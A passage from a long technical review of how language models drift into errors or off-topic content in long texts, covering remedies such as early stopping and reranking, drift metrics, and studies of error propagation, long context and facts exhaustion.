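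The other rule uses the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT to score how much each sentence disagrees with three other samples. The program stops just before any sentence whose score is more than a set percentage above the first sentence's. Spataru and colleagues chose this signal after comparing several on 4,516 sentences. Its correlation with factual accuracy was −0.41, while measures based on the model's own token probabilities had almost no correlation with it.

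The rule compares each sentence with the first one because a fixed limit fails for obscure people, whose first sentences are often already over it. With a fixed limit, precision reached 88.7%, but 272 of the 500 passages were left empty.

Reranking is meant to improve the text rather than shorten it. The model writes five versions of each sentence. The program discards any that have already appeared and keeps the one that agrees best with the other samples. Reranking can be combined with early stopping.

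| Method | Facts per text | Factual precision | Supported facts per text | Supported facts, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 100% |
| Ideal stop at the drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 42% |
| End marker in top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 43% |
| End marker in top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 3.8 | 19% |
| Sampling score up 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 11.4 | 58% |
| Sampling score up 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 46% |
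| Sampling score up 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 6.8 | 35% |
| Reranking, full length | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 110% |
| Reranking, stop at 50% | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 59% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published fact counts and precision. Spataru and colleagues give a lower figure, 53.7%, for reranking with an early stop, apparently because they compare it with the full-length reranked text and not with the baseline.

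The ideal stop, which assumes perfect knowledge of the drift point, removed 92% of the unsupported facts but also 58% of the supported ones. One would expect this if many passages drift in the first few facts and then continue with a mixture of true and false ones.

Among the practical rules, the sampling score was clearly better than the end marker, with precision almost ten points higher at about the same length, 13 or 14 facts. It is less clear how much of either rule's gain comes from detecting drift. The opening sentences of a biography are usually the most accurate, so any method that shortens the text should raise precision. A comparison with stopping after a fixed number of sentences would have settled this, but Spataru and colleagues don't report one.

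Reranking was the only remedy that raised precision without losing supported facts. It cut unsupported facts from about 24 per text to 19, which still left nearly half of the text wrong. It took roughly 40 times as much computation as ordinary writing. Stopping by the sampling score took about eight times as much, while the end marker saved computation because the texts were shorter.

Spataru and colleagues also tried these methods on 5,000 Wikipedia topics of all kinds, comparing each text with the real article. Reranking improved all four automatic measures. For example, the share of generated questions with the same answer in the text and the article rose from 30.9 to 36.5. Stopping at the end marker raised that share to 36.6 but lowered both measures based on extracted facts, one of them from 19.5 to 12.7. Whether early stopping helps outside biographies therefore depends on the measure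 used.

A gentler remedy is to make a doubtful statement vaguer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) notes that a sentence such as "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains several claims, and a model may have high confidence in some and low confidence in others. Its method, Selective Abstraction, keeps the sentence but reduces detail only where the model's confidence is low. For Tove Aldersund, the invented botanist, "born on 12 May 1891" might become "born in the late 19th century", which is correct even though the year was wrong. This seems better suited to an encyclopedia than cutting off the rest of the article.

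### Why looking facts up didn't help

The last remedy was to let Llama 2 70B call Atlas, a separate question-answering model that retrieves documents, while it wrote. The prompt included one example call. With a single call, precision was 43.9%, slightly below the baseline. With unlimited calls it rose to 54.4%, but the texts had only 19 facts on average and 54 of the 500 had none. Early stopping gave texts of similar length that were about ten points more accurate.

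Llama 2 could not identify when it needed to look something up. It asked Atlas many unnecessary questions and could not handle wrong answers. After finishing a biography, it sometimes started a new paragraph about the API calls themselves, with openings such as "To make API calls use this method". This text was irrelevant and made up, so the calls, which were meant to reduce drift, had introduced a new form of it. The most improved biographies were those in which the model had asked a simple question about almost every fact.

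These results say more about Llama 2 than about looking things up, since web access made gpt-5-thinking's biographies more accurate in OpenAI's 2025 tests.

### True facts about something else

The drift score depends on which facts are supported and where they appear in the text, and it has no separate label for relevance. Suppose one article gives ten true facts about Aldersund and then ten invented ones, while another gives the same ten true facts and then ten true facts about her colleague Henrik Moe. If the judge marks the facts about Moe as unsupported because they don't belong, both articles score 1, although only the second has left its subject. If the judge accepts them because they are true, the second article has no unsupported facts and scores 0.5, the same as an accurate article that stays on its subject.

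Spataru and colleagues intend the first treatment, and argue that their labels cover relevance because a fact counts as correct only if it fits the context. Their examples apply this rule inconsistently. "Mariah Carey is a singer" is marked false in a text about Iggy Azalea, while "Melbourne is a city in Australia" is marked true in another, although it isn't about Azalea either. The labels also miss some kinds of incoherence. They can catch a second birth year, but a biography that jumps back and forth between decades would score no lower if each fact were true.

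To measure off-topic drift, a program has to judge relevance separately from truth. SAFE, the fact checker that uses Google, has a language model decide whether each claim is relevant to the question before searching for evidence. The example from SAFE's developers is an answer about the Eiffel Tower that includes the claim that the Nile is in Egypt.

Song and colleagues objected to this step. They ran SAFE on five texts, and it removed 11% of the 211 claims, or about 23. Of these, 58% were relevant and should have stayed. In an answer about beautifully decorated castles, for instance, SAFE removed the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily, which the writer had offered as an example of a beautiful castle.

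The other 42% were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or weren't claims at all. So none of the removed claims was a true fact about a different subject, which is what the check was designed to catch. Song and colleagues say they never saw a model drift off topic in the way the Nile example suggests. Their test, which used only five texts, shows that the check makes mistakes on texts that stay on topic, but it didn't measure how well the check works on texts that drift.

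The later filter that Amatya and colleagues applied to biographies found irrelevant claims but had a similar weakness. In the human audit, it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but often wrong about those it removed. Judges of this kind seem too strict, so the share of claims they remove probably overstates how far a text has drifted.

SAFE also doesn't penalize drift. It drops irrelevant claims from the count, so an article with ten good facts about Aldersund and thirty about Iceland would score the same as one that stopped after the first ten. Developers who want to discourage drift have to add a separate penalty or reward. FactGRPO, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, includes a relevance reward scored by a language model, but 36% of the biographies from the model they trained this way still contained an off-topic claim. Adding the relevance reward had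 made no noticeable difference compared with an earlier run without it.

### Keywords chosen by experts

*DR. BENCH* (2025) measures drift in long research reports by counting keywords. It has 214 tasks, such as writing a report on a technology or sporting event. For each task, experts picked five anchor keywords that a focused report should use and five deviation keywords that suggest it has drifted off topic. For example, "women" is a deviation keyword for a task about men's football, and "fuel cars" and "motorcycles" are deviation keywords for one about electric vehicles.

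For each keyword, the program divides the number of times it appears by an expected number, with a maximum of 1. It multiplies the result by a relevance rating from 1 to 5, given by GPT-4o and divided by 5. Averaging over the five keywords gives a value between 0 and 1 for each list, and then

omission = 1 − average for the anchor keywords

deviation = average for the deviation keywords

drift = 0.7 × omission + 0.3 × deviation

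Suppose an article about Aldersund uses four of its five anchor keywords often enough, all with the top rating, and never uses the fifth. Omission is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If the article also uses one deviation keyword, "Iceland", as often as expected or more, with a rating of 3, deviation is 0.6/5 = 0.12. The drift score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.176.

Most of this score comes from the missing anchor keyword and very little from Iceland. Devoting half the article to Iceland's mosses would hardly change the score, because repeating one deviation keyword can never add more than 0.06. An article that used all the anchor keywords and all the deviation keywords would still score only 0.3, while one that used none of either would score 0.7. *DR. BENCH* sets these weights to emphasize omissions, so the score is closer to a measure of coverage than of drift. It also doesn't account for where the words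 appear, so it can't locate where a text leaves its subject.

Keywords are crude in other ways too. A good report on electric vehicles will probably compare them with fuel cars, and a report can drift in a direction no expert predicted.

The 13 systems tested had drift scores in a narrow range, from 0.47 for Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research to 0.55. The main results give only the combined score, so it is unclear whether the reports went off topic or just left out words that the experts expected. Drift still affected the ranking, because the benchmark multiplies each report's quality score by 1 − drift. Kimi K2 had the highest quality score but came fourth overall, largely because of its drift score.

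People checked about 35% of the scores the language model assigned and agreed with 99.3% of those they checked. This suggests that the individual ratings are reliable, but it doesn't show that readers would agree that a report with a high drift score had strayed from its topic.

### Word overlap between the beginning and the end

The simplest measure needs no experts and no judge. Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, a paper on a new way of generating text, compares the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the first third of a text with those in the last third:

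topic drift = 1 − words in both thirds / words in either third

If each third has ten different content words and they share two, the drift is 1 − 2/18 = 0.89.

Naparstek applied this measure to short texts written from 50 prompts. An ordinary model that always chose the most likely token had a drift of 0.45, while the other six methods scored between 0.88 and 0.97. Naparstek points out that the low-scoring model had got stuck repeating itself, so the same words appeared at the beginning and end of its texts. When a penalty prevented the repetition, the same model's drift rose to 0.97. Repetition therefore lowers the score, although Spataru and colleagues count it as a form of drift.

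The high scores are also hard to interpret. A good biography starts with birth and childhood and ends with late work, death and legacy, and those parts need not share many words. Naparstek's comparison doesn't include texts written by people, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.9 is bad or normal.

The measure also seems to respond little to changes that a reader would notice. Some of Naparstek's texts slipped from an explanatory style into advertising, with phrases such as "This is where our team comes in!" A manual check found such shifts in three to five of ten texts before a change to the model and in none afterward. The word-overlap score moved only from 0.93 to 0.88 in one setting and from 0.95 to 0.92 in another. One would have expected a larger change, although a shift in style isn't the same as a shift in topic, and ten texts per setting is a small sample.

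Word counts and measures of meaning can give opposite results. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) studied how writing changes across a series of documents, not within a single text, using weighted word counts and sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The human writers drifted more than the models in roughly 70% to 80% of the matched pairs when drift was measured with embeddings, but in only about a quarter when it was measured with word counts. The models had varied their vocabulary while saying much the same things. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which compares repeated answers to one prompt, also warns that measuring word overlap can make harmless paraphrasing look like drift.

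### Model judges checked against people

Newer work mostly uses a language model to judge whether a text stays on topic. *Thomson* (2026) describes the evaluation of a system that writes long research reports. The evaluation scores relevance, meaning how far the content addresses the topic of the query, separately from factuality, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims. The developers calibrated the scores against human experts. Separate scores avoid the main ambiguity of the semantic drift score, because a true digression lowers relevance while an invented detail about the right subject lowers factuality.

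*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) measured how often such a judge agrees with a person. GPT-5 was given pairs of chatbot replies, one written with the full conversation in view and the other with only part of it, and judged which stayed more on topic or whether they tied. One of the researchers scored 80 of the pairs by hand and reached the same verdict in 75 (94%). The two agreed on overall quality in 74 of the 80.

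That is much higher agreement than people had with the filters for single claims, but the task was easier. The judge compared two whole replies, and if many of the pairs tied, high agreement would be easy to reach. The human verdicts also came from one person involved in the study. Neither study tested whether its judge could identify which paragraph of a long article has left the subject, which is what an encyclopedia editor needs to know.

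The 2023 FActScore biographies already provide the material for such a test, since their irrelevant facts have a separate label. Replacing "unsupported" with "irrelevant" in the drift formula would give a score for off-topic drift alone, and shuffling the labels would show how much of that score was due to chance.

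## Length experiments: why longer texts contain a higher share of errors

A drift point shows where a text goes wrong but not why. A rising error rate has three common explanations, and each suggests a different remedy. Suppose the second half of a long article on Tove Aldersund, the invented botanist, has more errors than the first.

- Error propagation, or snowballing, means that earlier errors cause later ones. After inventing a gold medal, the model goes on to invent a ceremony and a speech. Catching the medal would have prevented the rest.
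- Long context means that the amount of text is itself the problem. The model has more and more words to take into account, and it handles them less well. Writing the article in separate sections would help.
- Facts exhaustion means that the model states what it knows best and then runs out. The later details would have been just as unreliable in the opening sentence, so only a shorter article or an outside source would help.

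### GPT-4o from 100 words to 500

Zhao and colleagues tested all three explanations on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They requested biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts differed only in the requested length. They checked the atomic facts with BAFE.

Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

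These averages understate how much less accurate the added text is, because the longer biographies also contain the easy opening facts. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, the 400 added words are about 89.5% correct:

(500 × 90.5 − 100 × 94.5) / 400 = 89.5

The same calculation gives 89.9% for the second hundred words and 89.4% for the 300 words after that, so nearly all of the fall in accuracy comes just after the first hundred words. This estimate is rough, since a 500-word biography isn't a 100-word one with more text attached, but sentence-level scores from another experiment show a similar pattern. The first sentence was 97.1% correct, the second 92.0%, and everything after the first 90.8%. GPT-4o seems to write a very accurate opening followed by text of fairly steady accuracy, which is not what one would expect if errors kept accumulating.

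### Does one error lead to the next?

To look for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported fact. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether errors tend to fall a given number of facts apart. With x(t) as the value at position t and m as the average of the series, the autocorrelation at a distance of k facts is

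r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m) × (x(t+k) − m) / Σ (x(t) − m)²

In a text with ten facts, two of them wrong, r(1) is 0.35 if the wrong facts are the fifth and sixth, and −0.28 if they are the third and eighth.

In the GPT-4o biographies, r(1) was about 0.1, and the values at greater distances were close to zero. A fact was somewhat more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong, but errors had no measurable link with facts further on. Even the link between neighboring facts may not be propagation, because a single invention, such as Aldersund's medal of 1923, can count as two unsupported facts in a row.

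The second test was an experiment in which the researchers made part of each biography's first sentence false and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| Opening sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
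| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The text that followed a falsified opening was a little better overall, possibly because it contained slightly fewer facts (58.6 on average, compared with 60.4).

This is good evidence that a wrong detail in the opening doesn't cause errors throughout a biography. It is weaker evidence about the next sentence, because with 183 biographies and a handful of facts in each second sentence, the test could easily miss a drop of two percentage points. The planted errors were also mild, since most of each opening sentence remained true and little in an actor's life depends on the exact date of birth. Calling Aldersund a chemist would probably cause more errors than changing her birthday, because the career described has to fit the occupation.

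### More text before, or more text on one topic

The test of long context used biographies with two sections. The first covered early life or personal life and varied in length. The second always covered the person's career in about 200 words, and the researchers scored only that section.

The precision of the career section barely changed when other sections grew longer. It fell from 92.50% to 92.26% when the section on early life grew from 100 words to about 400, and rose from 92.49% to 92.79% when the section on personal life grew from about 150 words to 450.

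The result also counts against error propagation, although Zhao and colleagues don't use it that way. A longer section on someone's early life should contain more false statements in total, so the career section had more errors before it as well as more words. Neither seems to have made the career section less accurate. But the test covers only a few hundred words of preceding text, and an encyclopedia article can run to several thousand.

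To test for facts exhaustion, the researchers compared texts on one topic with texts on two. In the one-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 on their career. In the two-topic condition, it wrote two answers with 200 words on each topic, in opposite orders. All answers were about 400 words long, and the total number of words on each topic was the same in both conditions.

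| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

Covering two topics instead of one raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points for every pair of topics. If we take the two-topic figure as the precision of the first 200 words on a topic, the next 200 words have a precision of about 84% for early life and career and 80% for early life and personal life. This is what facts exhaustion predicts. The size of the effect is also similar to that in whole biographies, where doubling the length from 100 to 200 words lowered precision by 2.3 points.

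Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause, but the comparison doesn't fully separate it from error propagation. A false statement about someone's schooling is more likely to affect later statements about schooling than statements about the career, so changing topics could also interrupt error propagation. Falsifying the birth date in the first sentence doesn't settle this, because a birth date has few consequences within any topic.

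One of their examples fits the explanation poorly. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to 2009, while its 100-word biography dates it to February 2010. The model had not run out of knowledge about this appointment, since it gave a better date in the shorter biography.

### Less certain claims come later

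Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, studied position within a text instead of total length. They calculated the share of supported claims in each sentence and recorded the sentence's relative position, so the third of six sentences is at 50%. They then averaged the shares within each fifth of the text. The results for the hand-labeled ChatGPT biographies confirmed the decline that Min and colleagues had reported. Automatic scoring of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B also showed the highest share of supported claims at the beginning.

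For two Mistral models, by contrast, precision hardly changed with position, but the number of unsupported claims still grew. This is possible only if later sentences contain more claims, both supported and unsupported. A text that goes from 2 wrong claims out of 10 to 3 out of 15 has more errors but is no less reliable, because 20% of its claims are wrong in both cases.

The study's most useful test for choosing between explanations had ChatGPT judge its own claims. The researchers turned each claim into a question and answer, such as "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" and "American", and asked the model whether the answer was true. They then asked again with the extra option "None of the above". With this option, the model often abandoned its earlier "true" verdict on true claims, more often for those from later in the biography, but it almost never changed its verdict on false claims.

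ChatGPT judged each claim without seeing the rest of the biography, so neither earlier errors nor the length of the text could have influenced its judgments. It was apparently less sure of the later claims to begin with, even when they were correct, which supports facts exhaustion. In the newer models, however, these self-judgments varied little with position although precision still fell, and Tu and colleagues suggest that error propagation may also contribute.

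They also derive a formula that links the self-judgments to precision. If K is the share of supported claims that a model accepts and U is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, then

precision = (1 − U) / (2 − U − K)

The formula assumes that the share of claims the model accepts equals the share that are true. With K at 0.5 and U at 0.2, precision is 0.62. Raising U to 0.5 lowers precision to 0.50, so a model that is better at spotting its errors appears to write less accurately. This follows from the assumption, because if the model accepts a smaller share of its claims, a smaller share must be true. The formula therefore doesn't show what causes errors.

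Giving models retrieved documents raised precision, but precision still fell as texts got longer. Presumably, a model can run out of useful documents as well as facts it reliably recalls from training.

### Defending an early mistake

The best-known evidence for snowballing comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds and put them to ChatGPT and GPT-4:

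- whether a number is prime, where the answer was always yes
- whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, where it was always no
- whether a list of flights connects two cities, where it was always no

Both models committed to yes or no in their first word more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 16.6%. They always justified their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and offered 13 × 745 as proof.

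The researchers then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked only about Hale, it answered that he went to Bowdoin. A lack of knowledge can't explain such errors, which occurred because the model had already written "yes" and only a false statement could support that answer.

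This shows that errors can propagate, but the questions were designed to make that happen. The models could not work out the answer before writing the first word, and once that word was wrong, any supporting example had to be false. When the models were asked to reason step by step first, they made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. In a biography, one error seldom forces another. A model that gets Aldersund's birthplace wrong can still get her university right. But if it invents a Nobel Prize for her, any year and field it gives for the prize will also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues expect snowballing in open-ended writing too, but they didn't test it there.

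The simplest form of error propagation is repetition. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later turns. Error rates rose from turn to turn in tasks that required citations but fell in programming tasks, perhaps because the later programming questions were narrower.

### Eleven open models

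In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) makes the most ambitious case for error propagation in long factual text. The study covers six Qwen3 models from Alibaba, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and three Llama models from Meta, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote 64 biographies, answered 401 prompts from LongFact++ (the enlarged LongFact set that Obeso and colleagues used for their probes), and described 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection of things people had asked chatbots about. Claude labeled the claims, using web search for the first two sets and a fixed collection of web pages for the third.

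A statistical model then estimated how the chance of an unsupported claim changes from the start of a text to the end, allowing each text its own level of difficulty. The chance rose significantly toward the end in 20 of the 22 combinations of language model and prompt set for biographies and LongFact++, and in 10 of 11 for WildHallucinations.

The paper's main claim is that larger models are less reliable because their error rates rise faster. It measures the relative rise, which is the increase divided by the starting error rate. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has a relative rise of 100%, while one that goes from 40% to 60% has a relative rise of 50%, even though its error rate increases by 20 percentage points rather than 2. Multiplying the published relative rise by the published starting error rate gives the rise in percentage points. These are the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++.

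| Parameters | Error rate at start | Relative rise | Rise in points | Error rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 8.8 | 71.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 18.6 | 56.9% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 22.9 | 49.4% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20.5 | 41.7% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15.4 | 34.1% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17.0 | 28.1% |

The last two columns are approximate because the starting rates and relative rises come from different straight-line fits, but the pattern is clear. From 4 billion parameters upward, the relative rise grows with model size, while the absolute rise does not grow and may shrink. The largest model makes fewer errors than the others at both the start and the end, and its final claims are about as reliable as the 4-billion model's first claims. The smallest model declines least, mainly because its accuracy is already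 low at the start.

Results on the other prompt sets are less clear. On biographies, a straight-line fit gives a rise of 24.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 22.3 for the 32-billion one, and less for the models in between. On WildHallucinations, the largest models look worse by this measure. The rise is about 24 points at 4 billion parameters and 40 at 32 billion, and it also grows from the smallest Llama model to the largest. But it is only 17 points for the 14-billion Qwen model, and variation this large is not surprising with 48 subjects. Larger models may lose more accuracy on some subjects, but the results don't support a general rule that they do, and they give even less support to the claim that larger models are less reliable overall.

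### How much more likely the next error is

Chakrabarti also compared claims that follow an unsupported claim with claims that follow a supported one. This comparison uses only texts that contain both supported and unsupported claims, to limit the influence of very easy and very hard subjects.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference in points |
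|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The claim that snowballing grows with scale is based on the ratio, but the difference stays at about 20 points as models grow from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The ratio rises because its denominator falls.

These figures are closer to those for GPT-4o than the two papers' conclusions suggest. If errors are coded as 1 and correct facts as 0, the autocorrelation between neighbors is roughly the error rate after an error minus the error rate after a correct fact. It is about 0.2 for the larger Qwen models and about 0.1 for GPT-4o. At an overall error rate of 9.5%, an autocorrelation of 0.1 means that the error rate is about 19% after an error and 9% after a correct fact, a ratio of 2.2. Zhao and colleagues call their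 result weak, while Chakrabarti describes a smaller ratio as mistakes that perpetuate themselves.

Neither number proves that one error causes another. Suppose errors fall at random in two equally long texts, at a rate of 20% in one and 80% in the other. Most of the errors are in the second text, so most errors have another error next to them. Pooling the two texts gives an error rate of 68% after an error and 32% after a correct claim, a ratio of 2.1, even though no error caused another. Restricting the sample to mixed texts doesn't prevent this, because both texts are mixed.

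For the 8-billion-parameter model, the whole effect would appear if error rates varied between texts with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The study's own position model estimates a spread of roughly that size, although its estimate also includes texts that are entirely right or entirely wrong. Differences in the language model's accuracy from subject to subject could therefore account for most of the 1.71.

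Even if the effect were entirely causal, it couldn't account for the full rise in errors over a whole text. If the 8-billion-parameter model starts with an error rate of 29%, the rate for the next claim is 0.29 + 0.21 × 0.29, or 35%. It then rises to 36% and levels off at 37%. The effect therefore adds about 8 points within three claims, while the measured rise on LongFact++ is about 20 points. Something else must contribute, unless the effects of several earlier errors add up.

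### Bias and risk

The paper's explanation is based on comparing a model with a stronger one, which it calls the oracle. For every possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the oracle's, which is positive if the model gives the token a higher probability than the oracle does. Bias is the average of these values, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Risk is their variance, which measures how much the disagreement varies from token to token.

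Suppose a model has written "Tove Aldersund was born in" and has three candidates for the next word. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Model | Oracle | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Bergen | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| Stavanger | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bias is 0.5 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.69 + 0 = 0.25, and the risk is 0.50. The average squared disagreement equals the squared bias plus the risk, 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56, so nearly all of it is risk. The average disagreement looks small because the model gives Oslo too much probability and Bergen too little, and the two errors partly cancel out. The disagreement on a single draw therefore depends heavily on which word the model draws.

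The model's own uncertainty is measured separately, as entropy. Calculating entropy requires only the first column of probabilities, while bias and risk also require the second. This is why Chakrabarti argues that a model can't detect its own risk. The term "risk" is somewhat misleading, since it refers to disagreement between two models rather than the chance of a false statement, and the oracle can also be wrong.

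All three measures jump at the first unsupported claim in a text. Entropy then falls halfway back to its usual level within one token, while risk takes three to five tokens. According to the paper, the model continues from a poorly chosen word with little uncertainty, even though its risk of another error is still raised.

The timing makes this explanation less convincing. The texts in the paper's main experiment contained about one claim for every 30 tokens. If the extra risk halves every four tokens, less than 1% of it is left after 30. A little does remain in the long run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, risk (measured as a standard deviation) settles at 0.82, compared with 0.75 before the error, which seems a small difference to cause a chain of fabrications.

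### Steering a model with a stronger one

The best evidence for a causal effect comes from an experiment in which the oracle ran alongside the model. Whenever the oracle gave a high probability to a token that the model gave a low one, the program adjusted the model's probabilities over the next few tokens, which reduced the risk to a set fraction and left the bias unchanged. The model then continued writing, and Claude checked the claims in the rest of the text.

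| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary writing | Unsupported claims, reduced risk | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

The texts didn't become shorter, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. Increasing the risk instead brought no improvement in the Qwen and OLMo models, so the benefit did not come from just any disturbance.

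The percentages are probably too high. Each Qwen and OLMo model had only about 20 texts, and Chakrabarti picked the best of a dozen settings for each model after seeing the results. The paper calls the figures a ceiling for this reason and because the method needs access to a stronger model. Anyone with that access could have the stronger model write the article instead.

The experiment also may not have interrupted error propagation. The program intervened at 16 to 48 of the roughly 256 tokens in each text, so the oracle influenced the writing throughout, and many of the errors it prevented may have been new ones rather than results of earlier errors. Reducing risk also doesn't necessarily make a text more accurate. In the Aldersund example, halving the risk without changing the bias lowers Oslo from 0.50 to 0.33 and Bergen from 0.30 to 0.08, and raises Stavanger from 0.20 to 0.59. The method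 favors words on which the two models agree, even when the oracle gives another word a higher probability. In real texts, those may often be safe, unspecific words. Counting claims wouldn't reveal this, because "she studied plants" and "she described 40 species of lichen" are one claim each.

A narrower version of the experiment tests the question more directly. It reduced the risk only between two consecutive false claims, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But every pair was chosen because its second claim was false, so some of those claims would have come out true if the model had regenerated the text without any adjustment. In the table of consecutive claims, half the claims that followed an error in the 8-billion-parameter model's texts were correct anyway. The intervention prevented 33% to 39% of the second errors in that model. Without a comparison in which the model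 regenerates the same text unadjusted, it is hard to say how many of these errors the adjustment prevented.

### Semantic entropy on consecutive fabrications

If a model becomes less uncertain again after an error, detectors that rely on its uncertainty should miss the errors that follow. Chakrabarti tested this by measuring semantic entropy for each false claim. A classifier judged whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the program calculated the entropy of how the answers split among those three groups.

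In four Qwen models, the score was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The weaker signal matters because there were 10,900 of these follow-up errors, compared with 2,858 first errors, although the smallest model produced over 40% of the follow-up errors.

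The paper's explanation doesn't fit this test well. The model wrote each of the 25 answers separately, starting from the original prompt and not continuing from the first error, so any increase in confidence caused by that error could not have affected them.

A better explanation for the result may be that the other answers often don't mention the claim being checked. Suppose a text says that Aldersund was born in Stavanger, and of the 25 other answers, 10 agree and 15 name another town. The entropy is 0.67. The text then describes a made-up medal and names the person who presented it. If none of the other answers mentions the presenter, all 25 fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is 0, the same as for a fact that every answer confirms. Details that elaborate on a fabrication are especially likely to be missing from other answers. A detector that counted a missing claim as disagreement,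 as the prompting version of SelfCheckGPT does, might not have this weakness.

The published comparison covers only false claims. It shows that the signal is weaker on consecutive fabrications, but establishing that the detector fails on them would also require the scores for true claims in the same positions.

### When the facts are in the input

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that summaries also become less faithful to the source document toward the end, even though a model summarizing a document doesn't have to rely on memory and so shouldn't run out of facts in the same way. They had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, divided each summary into fifths and used a classifier to score how well the document supported each part.

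The table gives the scores for long summaries of the longest Wikipedia texts, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the other four fifths at every document length. Mistral's summaries showed no consistent pattern, and at six of the eight lengths the last fifth scored as well as the rest or slightly better. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, which suggests that a decline at the end isn't a normal feature of summaries.

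Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Near the end of a summary, Llama gave much more weight to its own text and less to the document, while Mistral's attention stayed about the same throughout. This is a form of the long-context explanation, but the evidence is mostly a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways. The closing sentences of a summary may also be more general, which would make them harder to match to the document.

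When Llama summarized the document in pieces and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0. This could be because the model handled less text at once, but each part also had its own supply of facts, so facts exhaustion could explain the result about as well.

Image captions show a similar rise. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports that an older vision model invented an object in 6.7% of the first object-mentioning claims in its captions, and in 19.9% of the fourth and later ones. The model can use the image throughout, but it tends to mention the obvious objects first, so after three or four claims there may be few left that are easy to see.

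### The same model with and without a decline

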